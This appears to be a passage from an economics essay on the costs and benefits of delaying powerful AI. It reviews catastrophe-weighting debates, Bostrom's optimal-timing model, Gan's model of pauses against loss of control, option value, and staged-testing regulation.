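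Nordhaus sets his threshold for γ at a + 1, which is one too high for the way he measures a. With the correct threshold, a γ of 3 would be enough for the worst disasters, which is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that economists often use. The γ of 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommended would still be too low. In any case, past collapses are weak evidence about AI, because other countries were still functioning during every one of them.

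Nordhaus's other objection, which is more useful for a decision about delay, is that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but not how any policy would change it. If nobody can stop the very largest asteroids, they have no bearing on how much to spend on deflecting smaller ones. Likewise, AI dangers that a delay would leave unchanged have no bearing on whether to delay.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) rejects the assumption that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption falls toward zero. Having nothing to consume usually means death, and people put a high but finite value on avoiding death, so the value of an extra dollar should stop rising at some point. The ceiling on utility in Jones's model doesn't provide this limit, because it only caps what people gain from getting richer.

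If the value of a dollar has an upper limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Pindyck compares two forecasts that both give about a 10 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C of warming. If the value of a dollar stops rising once people have lost 90 per cent of their consumption, a guaranteed dollar is worth about $12.50 under the thin-tailed forecast and $11.90 under the fat-tailed one. Although extreme warming is less likely under the thin-tailed forecast, warming that is very bad but less extreme is more likely.

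Weitzman had expected this reply and accepted that a limit makes the answer finite, but he pointed out that the answer then depends on where the limit is. When a is 4/3, a guaranteed dollar is worth about $63 if its value stops rising after a 99 per cent loss, and almost $300 if it stops rising after a 99.9 per cent loss. Nobody has evidence for choosing between those limits. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas about catastrophes than to the technical details.

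The calculations for the 90-day delay limit the loss from extinction by valuing it at $10 million for each person killed, so the theorem doesn't make them meaningless. Weitzman's warning still applies, because the required cut in risk depends directly on that limit, and counting future generations without discounting raises the limit enormously.

### Paying to avert several catastrophes

AI is only one of the things that might kill very large numbers of people. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which people would pay 10 per cent of GDP to avert if it were the only one. Paying that much to avert all twelve would take 120 per cent of GDP. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that averting every catastrophe may be a mistake even if averting each one passes a benefit-cost test by itself.

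Suppose two dangers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and averting either one costs a quarter of everyone's consumption. With γ = 2, Jones's formula gives a year of life a utility of 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a share of today's level.

| Dangers averted | Consumption left | Chance of survival | Utility if alive | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81% | 6.00 | 4.86 |
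| One | 75% | 90% | 5.67 | 5.10 |
| Both | 50% | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Averting either danger alone is worthwhile, but averting the second as well is not, because people who have already given up a quarter of their consumption suffer more from losing another quarter than they did from losing the first. If two agencies each studied one danger, both would recommend action, and following both recommendations would leave people worse off than following only one.

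Averting one danger can also make it more worthwhile to avert another. If two independent dangers each had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, averting one would raise the chance of survival from 25 to 50 per cent, and averting the other would then raise it to 100 per cent. Reducing the risk from AI is therefore worth more when other threats to survival are smaller.

Martin and Pindyck apply their method to seven dangers, including a pandemic virus and nuclear terrorism, but not to AI. A chart reproduced in Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* shows that the set worth averting depends in a complicated way on people's aversion to risk and their patience. This matters little for the 90-day delay, which costs about 0.3 per cent of a year's GDP. It could matter for a halt of many years, especially if governments were also paying for expensive protection against pandemics.

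### Maximin, precaution and fixed limits

Some people would use different decision rules when probabilities are as uncertain as they are for AI. These rules are easy to apply when only one option is dangerous, but they work less well when delay also leads to deaths.

Suppose releasing a system now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 340 million Americans. Waiting 90 days would halve that chance, but 10,000 patients would die for lack of a treatment. Expected deaths are 340,000 if the system is released now and 180,000 if it is delayed, so a standard analysis favours waiting.

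Under the maximin rule, the decision-maker compares only the worst result of each option and picks the least bad. Here the worst result is that everyone dies, whether the company waits or not, so the rule doesn't separate the two options. If waiting removed the danger completely, a decision-maker following the rule would wait, even if the original chance of everyone dying were 1 in a trillion and the 10,000 patients were certain to die.

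Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general but accepts it in four situations. In two of them, ordinary benefit-cost analysis might also support eliminating the worst case, because it is either fairly likely or so bad that it matters despite being improbable. The other two are fat-tailed risks and risks whose probability nobody can estimate. AI may well belong in the last group. But Sunstein also warns that the rule becomes hard to defend when removing a danger means giving up very large gains, which is the difficulty with advanced AI. He still regards the problem as unsolved, and describes the end of his *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) as a "(mildly desperate) request for help".

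The precautionary principle has a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, this would allow a delay without proof of danger, but someone would still have to work out whether the delay was cost-effective. Under stronger versions, nobody may start a risky activity until they have shown it to be safe. Sunstein has long objected that such a rule forbids every option when all of them are dangerous. In the example, neither the company nor the government can meet the rule, because the system may be unsafe and waiting may harm the patients. People who apply the rule usually avoid this problem by demanding proof only from whoever wants to do something new, which ignores the harm to patients from waiting.

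Regulators of dangerous industries often set fixed limits instead. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than a thousandth to nearby residents' risk of accidental death. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Some European regulators draw a line on a graph to show how rare accidents of each size must be. This limit gives catastrophes extra weight only if an accident ten times as deadly must be more than ten times as rare. Regulators first reject any option that breaks the limit, then compare the costs and benefits of the rest.

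Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed something similar for AI in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They want companies to decide how much risk would be too much, and then use that figure to set the capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Companies would mostly rely on the capability levels when making decisions, because they can measure a model's capabilities more reliably than its risks.

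Existing limits probably cannot be extended to cover extinction. Extending the British limit along a neutral line would allow a 1 in 34 billion chance each year of an accident that killed every American, and no safety test could show that a system met that limit.

A limit on releases also does not count the deaths that occur during a delay. If the limit in the example were 1 in 100,000, the system would exceed it both now and after 90 days. The company would have to keep waiting however large the system's benefits were, and about 40,000 patients would die each year if deaths continued at the same rate. Applying the limit to waiting as well might leave no permitted option. Rheinberger and Treich complain that such limits lack a good theoretical basis. In practice, though, a company cannot get around them by making optimistic claims about its product's benefits, which matters when most of the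 people at risk never agreed to the risk.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

Giving catastrophes more weight creates the opposite danger, that very improbable ones determine every decision. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, they should spend a large share of world income on deflecting it even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10 billion, or far less. If they instead value each life at $10 million and count only Americans, the spending is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 1 in 340.

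The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) that no theory handles this problem well. Suppose you can save 1,000 lives for certain, and someone offers to multiply the number by ten if you accept a 1 per cent cut in your chance of success. That looks like a good trade, and so does each repeat of it. After 2,000 trades, you have exchanged the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a chance of about 1 in 500 million of saving an unimaginably large number. To avoid this outcome, you must either refuse a tenfold gain at some point because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements has to add up to an improvement.

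The argument works only if the number of lives at stake can keep growing. If only people alive today count, the trades end after the seventh, when the prize is the lives of everyone on Earth and the chance of success is still about 93 per cent. Tiny probabilities are therefore mainly a problem for people who also count vast numbers of future lives.

One proposed remedy is to ignore any chance of disaster below some cutoff, such as 1 in a million. A cutoff makes more sense for the combined risk of a whole policy than for each decision. If it applied to each decision, a company could make 1,000 decisions that each carried a 1 in 2 million chance of disaster without counting any of that risk, although it would add up to about 1 in 2,000.

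Forecasts of AI catastrophe are far above such a cutoff. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise put the chance at about 1 in 800 by 2100. In the base case, the 90-day delay also needs to cut the risk by well over 1 in a million. The required cut falls far below that only if the analysis counts a billion years of future lives.

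## Choosing how long to wait while safety improves

The 90-day delay has a fixed length, so an analyst only has to decide whether it is worthwhile. But if safety work keeps lowering the risk, a company that has waited 90 days might gain by waiting another 90. The best time to stop waiting depends on how fast the risk falls and what people lose during the delay.

### A rule for when to launch

Suppose, as a deliberate simplification, that a very powerful AI system would end nearly all death from disease and old age, but might kill everyone when it is launched. Until the launch, people die at a rate of m a year. Safety work lowers the launch risk p at a rate of k a year, so after t years

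p = p₀ × e^(−kt)

where p₀ is the risk today. People alive now benefit only if they live until the launch and then survive it. The chance of both is

e^(−mt) × (1 − p)

Waiting another year costs about m × (1 − p), the share of people who die that year but would have survived a launch. It gains about k × p, the fall in launch risk. Waiting pays until the two are equal, which happens when the risk has fallen to

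p = m / (m + k)

With a death rate of 2.5 per cent and a starting risk of 50 per cent, the rule gives these waits:

| k | Fall in risk over a year | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait | People alive today who benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.9 years | 97% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.8% | 4.7 years | 85% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 9.2 years | 64% |
| 0.02 | 2% | Already low enough | None | 50% |

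The optimal wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. When k is 5, almost all the risk is gone within a year, so there is little reason to wait longer. When k is 0.02, waiting isn't worthwhile, because the first year removes 1 percentage point of risk while deaths during that year amount to a loss of 1.25 points. The longest optimal wait is 9.3 years, when k is about 0.08.

In the third row, the launch chosen under the rule has a 1 in 5 chance of killing everyone. The wait ends there, even though the launch isn't safe, because another year would lower the risk by 2 points but add 2 points in deaths.

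In this model, if the launch risk is small, a 90-day delay has to remove a risk of about 1 in 160 to be worthwhile, compared with 1 in 34,000 in the base case. It has to remove so much risk because everyone who dies during the delay would otherwise have lived for a very long time.

### Bostrom's surgery comparison

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this kind of argument in much more detail. He compares building superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human, to a dangerous operation on a heart patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. The patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up, and without surgery the disease will be fatal. The patient may still do well to wait for a better surgeon.

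The crudest version of the argument allows only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, people have 40 more years to live on average. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, and so live another 1,400 years on average. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

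which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33 per cent. Both figures count only people who are already alive, and they value a person's thousandth extra year as much as the first.

Bostrom's timing model uses almost the same rule as the table above, but waiting ends at a slightly lower risk, (m − m₁) / (m + k), where m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. His appendix also shows that, if later years aren't discounted, improving life after the launch raises this stopping point no higher than m / (m + k). Even an infinitely good future therefore doesn't justify launching while safety work is still removing risk faster than people are dying.

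The 2.5 per cent death rate comes from spreading deaths evenly over a 40-year life expectancy. That overstates the cost of a short wait, because most people die late in life. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the wait for a k of 0.5 rises from 4.7 to 7 years, and the 90-day delay has to remove about 1 in 530 instead of 1 in 160. (The rate is much higher for old and sick people, so the best date for them is earlier.)

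### Discounting and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table shows the wait he finds best at each step, assuming safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
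| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the present value of the longer lives that AI could bring. At a 3 per cent annual discount rate, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth 18. The now-or-never cutoff therefore drops from 97 to 44 per cent. Assuming that later life is also better restores some of the lost value and shortens the wait.

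The last row accounts for the fact that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26, from studies of how people choose between longer and shorter lives. This is much lower than the γ of 1.25 to 2 used earlier for consumption, and it applies to discounted years of life instead of dollars.

These changes matter little if safety work is fast. If it halves the risk each year from a starting risk of 50 per cent, every version recommends a wait of between 3.2 and 3.9 years. But if it removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, the four versions recommend no wait, 29 years, no wait and 4.4 years, so an analyst who expects slow progress has little reason to trust any of them.

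### Pausing once the system exists

The pace of safety research will probably vary. Before a system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones. Once it is built, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very fast progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent when the system is ready, and k is 2 for the first six months and 0.1 afterwards. During the first six months, under the rule, the company should wait until the risk falls to 1.2 per cent, but the risk reaches only 7.4 per cent before progress slows. The lower k then raises the stopping point to 20 per cent, so the company should launch at six months. Further waiting would reduce the risk too slowly to justify the deaths during the delay.

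In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause after the system is ready lasts months or a few years. When the decision-maker can also speed up the earlier work, doing so is often best, because a year of delay before the system exists leads to as many deaths as a year of delay afterwards but improves safety less. He summarises the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Testing gives the company more information about how dangerous its particular system is. Bostrom starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent. The company runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system's probability of failing a test equals its current risk. At the first test the average risk is 40 per cent. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 per cent and a failure raises it to 64 per cent. Unlike a fixed delay, this approach lets the company launch early if the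 system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

The gain from testing is small in Bostrom's model, partly because the tests are infrequent and crude. They can identify a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Testing also has no value if the company would launch regardless of the results, and a fatal launch is irreversible.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

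Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are already alive. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic argued that this choice determines the conclusion, because if only the present generation matters, and only AI can make it nearly immortal, then of course humanity should gamble. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think this view is the whole of ethics, and that he wanted to work out what it implies, as he had done for the opposite view in *Astronomical Waste*. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on living people than on future ones. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

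The critic is right about that, and the simple model can include it. Suppose people value humanity's survival, apart from their own, as much as the long lives of everyone alive today. Waiting doesn't reduce that part of the prize, so with a k of 0.1, the best wait rises from 9.2 to about 17 years. Jan Kulveit similarly objected that living people want their children to have good lives and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that they do, but noted that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch.

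The assumption of 1,400-year lives matters about as much. With a k of 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 per cent, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 9.5 years under that assumption, but 20 years if a successful launch adds only 20 years to life expectancy.

Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. One commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such medical advances are. He does test what would happen if death rates fell sharply before the launch. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the pauses become longer, but not dramatically so. Without discounting, cutting the death rate to a tenth in the simple model raises the wait from 9.2 years to 30. Bostrom replied to the commenter that longevity research has been slow so far, though weaker AI systems might speed it up. He takes this as another reason to pause late, if at all.

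The formula also fails to distinguish a risk to everyone from certain death for most people. Bostrom notes that p could also stand for the share of the population expected to die. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each would pass the 97 per cent cutoff. Hardly anyone would accept that. The commenter cousin_it added that some outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, and these don't appear in the model.

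Bostrom's main worry is that a pause could go badly. It might come too early, push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. Chips and methods might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. He therefore says his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

In the simple model with a k of 0.1, waiting 9.2 years is better than launching now unless the pause has more than a 57 per cent chance of achieving nothing. If a failed pause would also raise the launch risk from 50 to 75 per cent, that limit falls to 31 per cent. Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which a leading company uses up its own lead, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts such leads at a few months, far too short for most of the waits in his tables.

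### If AI brings wealth instead of long life

Houlden's extension of Jones's growth model is a useful check because it leaves out life extension. In Jones's *The AI Dilemma*, AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year and brings a 1 per cent yearly hazard of extinction while it runs. Jones held that hazard fixed, but in Houlden's extension, pausing before running AI lowers it.

Houlden found that a six-month pause that cut the hazard to 0.9 or 0.95 per cent usually did more harm than good, and helped only when the curvature of utility was low. The best length of pause was also zero in most cases. In August 2025 he reported that the code behind the result on pause length had found a local optimum instead of the global one. The corrected code gives a pause as the best choice in some cases.

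The six-month result is also hard to reproduce. With γ at 2 and a discount rate of 2 per cent, a pause that cuts the hazard to 0.9 per cent raises the value of the future by about 0.2 per cent. If waiting reduces the hazard at a rate of 10 per cent a year, the best pause is about 14 years, and at 20 per cent a year it is about 11 years.

These pauses are long for such a small hazard. When AI only makes people richer, waiting a year reduces the value of their future by about 0.1 per cent. In Bostrom's model, it reduces that value by 2.5 per cent, because that share of people die during the wait and lose centuries of life. His case for short waits therefore depends mostly on AI ending old age and only a little on faster growth.

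### When waiting is dangerous too

In Bostrom's main model, all the danger from AI comes at the launch. A company can keep a finished system for a year, and the only cost is that people go on dying of other causes. Gan instead combines the danger from having a technology with the danger from developing it, which here means using a capable model and advancing to a stronger one. A pause stops only the danger from advancing:

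monthly hazard = (danger from use + danger per advance × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard.

Gan applies this to the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at nearly every mental task, using numbers based on judgments by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Strict safety rules would cut this chance to 40 per cent, which Gan treats as the effect of a one-year pause at the start. This requires a month of safety research at the usual effort to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured how productive such research is, and Gan spends the rest of the paper examining what happens if it is less productive than this.

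A regulator in the model promises to keep the total hazard below about 5 per cent a month. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't catch up. Before any safety work, the last AI model's hazard from use alone is 57 times the ceiling. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, halving the hazard takes 2.9 months, so getting below the ceiling takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, the regulator can't keep both promises under any rule.

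Gan's own policy keeps them if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed value. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, development needs only an eighth of the total, and nearly all the rest can go to safety. The risk falls from 75 per cent to at most 8 per cent. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service.

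Gan doesn't compare that loss with the risk, but we can use the break-even formula to do so. If the five years of service were worth $5 trillion to Americans, the loss would be $650 billion. If losing control of AI would kill everyone, the policy would break even by removing a 1 in 5,200 risk of that happening. In the scenario, it lowers the risk by at least 67 percentage points, so its benefits would far exceed the loss even with a much lower estimate of the danger.

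Gan's results also count against the advice to hurry first and pause late. In the main scenario, a one-year pause with extra safety work is best at the very start, when it cuts the risk to 15 per cent. Late in the period, the AI models in use are already so dangerous that pausing adds risk. A later pause is clearly better only if stronger AI models triple the productivity of safety research and half of what researchers learned earlier stops being useful. The best pause then starts in the tenth month and leaves a risk of 27 per cent instead of 30. Bostrom's late pause looks better if a company can study a finished system without really using it, so the two analyses differ mainly in how dangerous that is.

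### Rules for an unknown rate of progress

Gan compares six rules. The table shows the risk that remains under each when safety research is as productive as assumed, half as productive or a quarter as productive. The risk at full speed is 75 per cent in every column. Each rule is adjusted to cause a year's delay, except the safety minimum, which causes none.

| Rule | As assumed | Half | A quarter |
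|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 16% | 40% | 60% |
| One-year pause, freed computing power goes to safety | 20% | 40% | 54% |
| Minimum share for safety, taken from customers | 46% | 60% | 68% |
| One-year pause, all computing power goes to customers | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 65% | 96% | Over 99% |
| Companies must use older models for their own research | 68% | 81% | 87% |

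The ceiling does badly because it slows development only near the end, when each extra month of use is most dangerous. It limits the monthly hazard but not the total risk, and a hazard of 5 per cent a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. If research were half as productive, keeping the original ceiling would require 25 months of delay and still leave a risk of 82 per cent.

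That comparison assumes the risk at full speed stays at 75 per cent. If weaker research leaves the full-speed risk at 94 per cent, the same ceiling lowers the risk to 88 per cent but lengthens the delay to 33 months. In both cases, keeping to the ceiling means breaking the 12-month promise.

If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the risk by 5 points because companies spend longer with each dangerous model. An early pause still lowers it by about 5 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company then passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. Bostrom worries about this same leap ahead, and it helps here only because Gan assumes that doubling the speed of advance no more than doubles its danger per month. If rushing makes mistakes much more likely, the early pause could raise the risk too.

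The percentages in the table are only as reliable as the judgments behind them, and many forecasters would start with a risk far below 75 per cent. Gan repeats the analysis with starting risks of 25, 10 and 5 per cent, and the productivity needed to keep both promises stays the same as long as the ceiling is lowered in proportion. Better evidence about productivity would also reduce the loss to customers from keeping the promises. If a regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, that loss would fall from 13 to 4.1 per cent of five years of service.

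## Waiting to learn when deployment is hard to reverse

Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody makes a system safer in the meantime, because people may find out whether it is dangerous before they commit to it. The option value of waiting is what they gain by keeping the choice open until they know more.

### Release now or wait a year

Suppose a company can release an AI system this year or next, and that only these two years matter. The system brings $10 billion of benefits a year. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does $40 billion of damage a year. On average, a year of use is worth $10 billion − 0.2 × $40 billion = $2 billion.

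If the company releases the system now and can never withdraw it, the expected net benefit over the two years is $4 billion. Suppose instead that waiting a year would show for certain whether the system is harmful. The company would lose the first year's benefits, but it would release the system only if it were safe, for an expected benefit of 0.8 × $10 billion = $8 billion. Waiting is better, even though an immediate release would do more good than harm on average.

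The answer changes if the company can withdraw the system, or if people discover the harm only by using it.

| Can the company withdraw it? | What reveals the harm? | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Time | $4bn | $8bn |
| Yes | Time | $10bn | $8bn |
| No | Only use | $4bn | $2bn |
| Yes | Only use | $10bn | $2bn |

A company that can withdraw the system gets the first year's $2 billion and still avoids the damage in the second year. If the harm shows up only in use, a company that waits learns nothing and faces the same risk a year later. Waiting is better only when the release is irreversible and the company can learn about the harm without releasing the system.

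Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developing wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion about a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make too many irreversible decisions, even if they don't mind risk. In the example, such a planner would expect to learn nothing, compare $4 billion with $2 billion, and release the system. Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value" is the $6 billion that this planner should add to the value of waiting.

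Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. Their option value is the value of the best plan that allows waiting ($8 billion here) minus the value of the best choice between now and never ($4 billion), which leaves $4 billion. Both this measure and quasi-option value favour waiting in this example. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that the two are formally equivalent, but the OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites later work showing that they are related but distinct.

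Option value has some history in American regulation. Livermore (2013) argues that the government drills for offshore oil too early when it ignores what it could learn by waiting. The 2023 draft of Circular A-4 suggested considering option value for some rules on exhaustible resources and endangered species. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* argues that agencies should do this far more widely, and should also consider how easily they could revoke a regulation.

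Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where waiting may avoid wasted spending but allows warming that nobody can reverse. Deaths that an AI system could have prevented during a delay are a similar loss, and an analyst should count preventing them among the first year's benefits of deployment.

### When time reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the argument to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance, which falls to 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40.

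If the disaster comes, each sector using the technology has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to switch back. It then suffers damage of one to five times its output for ever. The damage grows as the technology improves, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. A sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Their product starts at 0.5 per cent a year.

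The table gives the share of sectors using the new technology, calculated from the model's formulas. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Firms are assumed to bear only part of the damage. For example, a firm bears half if the damage is four times its output.

| Years without a disaster | Best share, 2.6% growth | Firms' choice, 2.6% growth | Best share, 3.8% growth | Firms' choice, 3.8% growth |
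|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |

The best adoption path is convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. The safest sectors switch first, and more dangerous ones follow as confidence builds. When the chance of disaster halves, society can accept roughly twice as much potential damage in the next sector to switch. Firms reason the same way but switch too early because other people bear much of the damage.

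The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades, because its potential damage also grows faster and most of its benefits lie so far in the future that a few years' delay loses little by comparison. This result depends on a discount rate of 4 per cent, barely above the 3.8 per cent growth rate, and on the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same however rich people become. If damage is small compared with output, faster growth favours faster adoption instead.

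The long waits also depend on assumptions that look doubtful for AI. In the model, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society loses almost nothing by ignoring it at first. If it were 25 per cent more productive at the start, the first sectors should switch immediately in the slower-growth case, though the last would still wait 34 years. The speed of learning matters more. If a disaster would arrive after two years on average instead of 20, all sectors should switch within about 12 years.

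A government could keep firms from switching too early by taxing each sector for the expected damage that its firms ignore. In the slower-growth case, a sector with potential damage of four times its output would start with a tax of 71 per cent of output. Such taxes work in the model, but they require detailed knowledge of every sector. A single tax rate for all sectors is simpler and would delay them all, but it can't change the order in which they switch. For example, social media companies may still switch first when they ought to switch last, if AI-written disinformation is profitable for them and very bad for democracy.

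The government can use limits by sector to correct the order in which sectors adopt AI, letting low-damage sectors choose freely and barring the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some limit of this kind always improves on no regulation, and that combining it with a uniform tax is better still. Regulators would need a rough idea of which uses are most dangerous, but not an exact damage figure for each.

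### When only use reveals the danger

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, rejects that model's assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. He calls this "lab learning". In his own model, the chance of discovering a harm rises with the share of people using the system. He has in mind harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which depend on how people respond and are hard to study in a laboratory.

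If a company can withdraw the system, learning through use favours a faster release, even for a pessimist. Suppose the chance of harm in the two-year example is 30 per cent. A year of use then loses $2 billion on average, but it shows whether the system is safe, and a safe system is worth $10 billion in the second year. The total is −2 + 0.7 × 10 = $5 billion. With b for the yearly benefit, d for the damage and δ for the weight on the second year, a release is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below

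(1 + δ) × b / (d + δ × b)

which is 40 per cent when both years count equally. (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would wrongly raise the limit to 67 per cent.)

If the company can't withdraw the system, a partial release may be best. Suppose the chance of discovering any harm equals the share of the population that gets the system. With a 20 per cent chance of harm, a company that could learn nothing from use should release the system to everyone, which is worth $4 billion. A company that learns from use should release it to two-thirds of people in the first year, which is worth $4.7 billion. With a 26 per cent chance of harm, a company that could learn nothing shouldn't release the system at all, but one that learns from use should release it to 47 per cent of people.

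Environmental economists had the same argument decades earlier. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accepted that the case for waiting weakens if only development reveals its consequences, as when a company has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil. But they thought that research could answer most questions about environmental damage without any development. They also asked how much development it takes to learn anything. If releasing the AI system to 5 per cent of people were certain to reveal any harm, that release would be worth $7.8 billion even if the company could never withdraw the system from those people, compared with $8 billion for learning without any release.

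In the opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that AI's unintended effects will probably be hard to reverse, and recommends small experiments instead of a pause. The disagreement between Gans and Acemoglu and Lensman is therefore narrower than whether to speed up or slow down.

### A beta test, then a decision

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask how a government should oversee such experiments when it disagrees with developers about the danger. In their model, a developer can release a system to a limited number of users as a beta test, then either release it to everyone or withdraw it. Developers are more optimistic than society and bear only part of the harm.

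The usual economic remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm. This works if the regulator and the developer share the same beliefs and the developer can pay. But suppose the regulator in the two-year example puts the chance of harm at 40 per cent and the developer puts it at 10 per cent. The regulator expects $16 billion of damage a year, which is more than the $10 billion benefit. The developer expects to pay only $4 billion, so it releases the system to everyone.

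The regulator could instead charge the $16 billion in advance. That would stop the full release, but the developer would still test on too many people. Suppose that testing on a quarter of the population has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the truth, and that the chance rises with the square root of the number of users. The regulator would test on 25 per cent of people, while the developer, who is confident of good news, would test on 56 per cent. The regulator would need to know what the developer believes to correct this with a tax, but the developer would pretend to be worried to pay less.

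The best policy in the model has two stages. In the first, the regulator either allows a full release or limits the size of the initial test. After the test, it approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer always wants a test at least as large as the limit. The rule also works when a developer can't pay for all the damage. In an earlier version of the paper, however, Guerreiro and colleagues found that mandatory testing or approval was insufficient, and favoured combining testing with liability.

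"Best" here means best given the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right about the danger, the rule wastes time and may block a good system. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on harm work better when developers know much more than regulators and mostly agree with them. They also warn that large companies may capture the regulator.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview has been cited as a real example of a company choosing a beta test, but the example is imperfect. The selected partners could report faults and find out how useful the model was to defenders, but Anthropic could learn little from their behaviour about what criminals would do with it.

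### Which assumptions fit which systems

A program that looks for tumours in scans suits the two-stage rule well. Developers can test it on old scans from patients whose outcomes doctors already know, and hospitals can then run it alongside their usual checks. If it misses too many tumours, they can switch it off. Some patients may suffer irreversible harm, but a small trial limits their number. Once the program has passed these tests, waiting much longer has little option value. Gans also thinks testing before release suits medical products better than AI whose effects depend on human behaviour.

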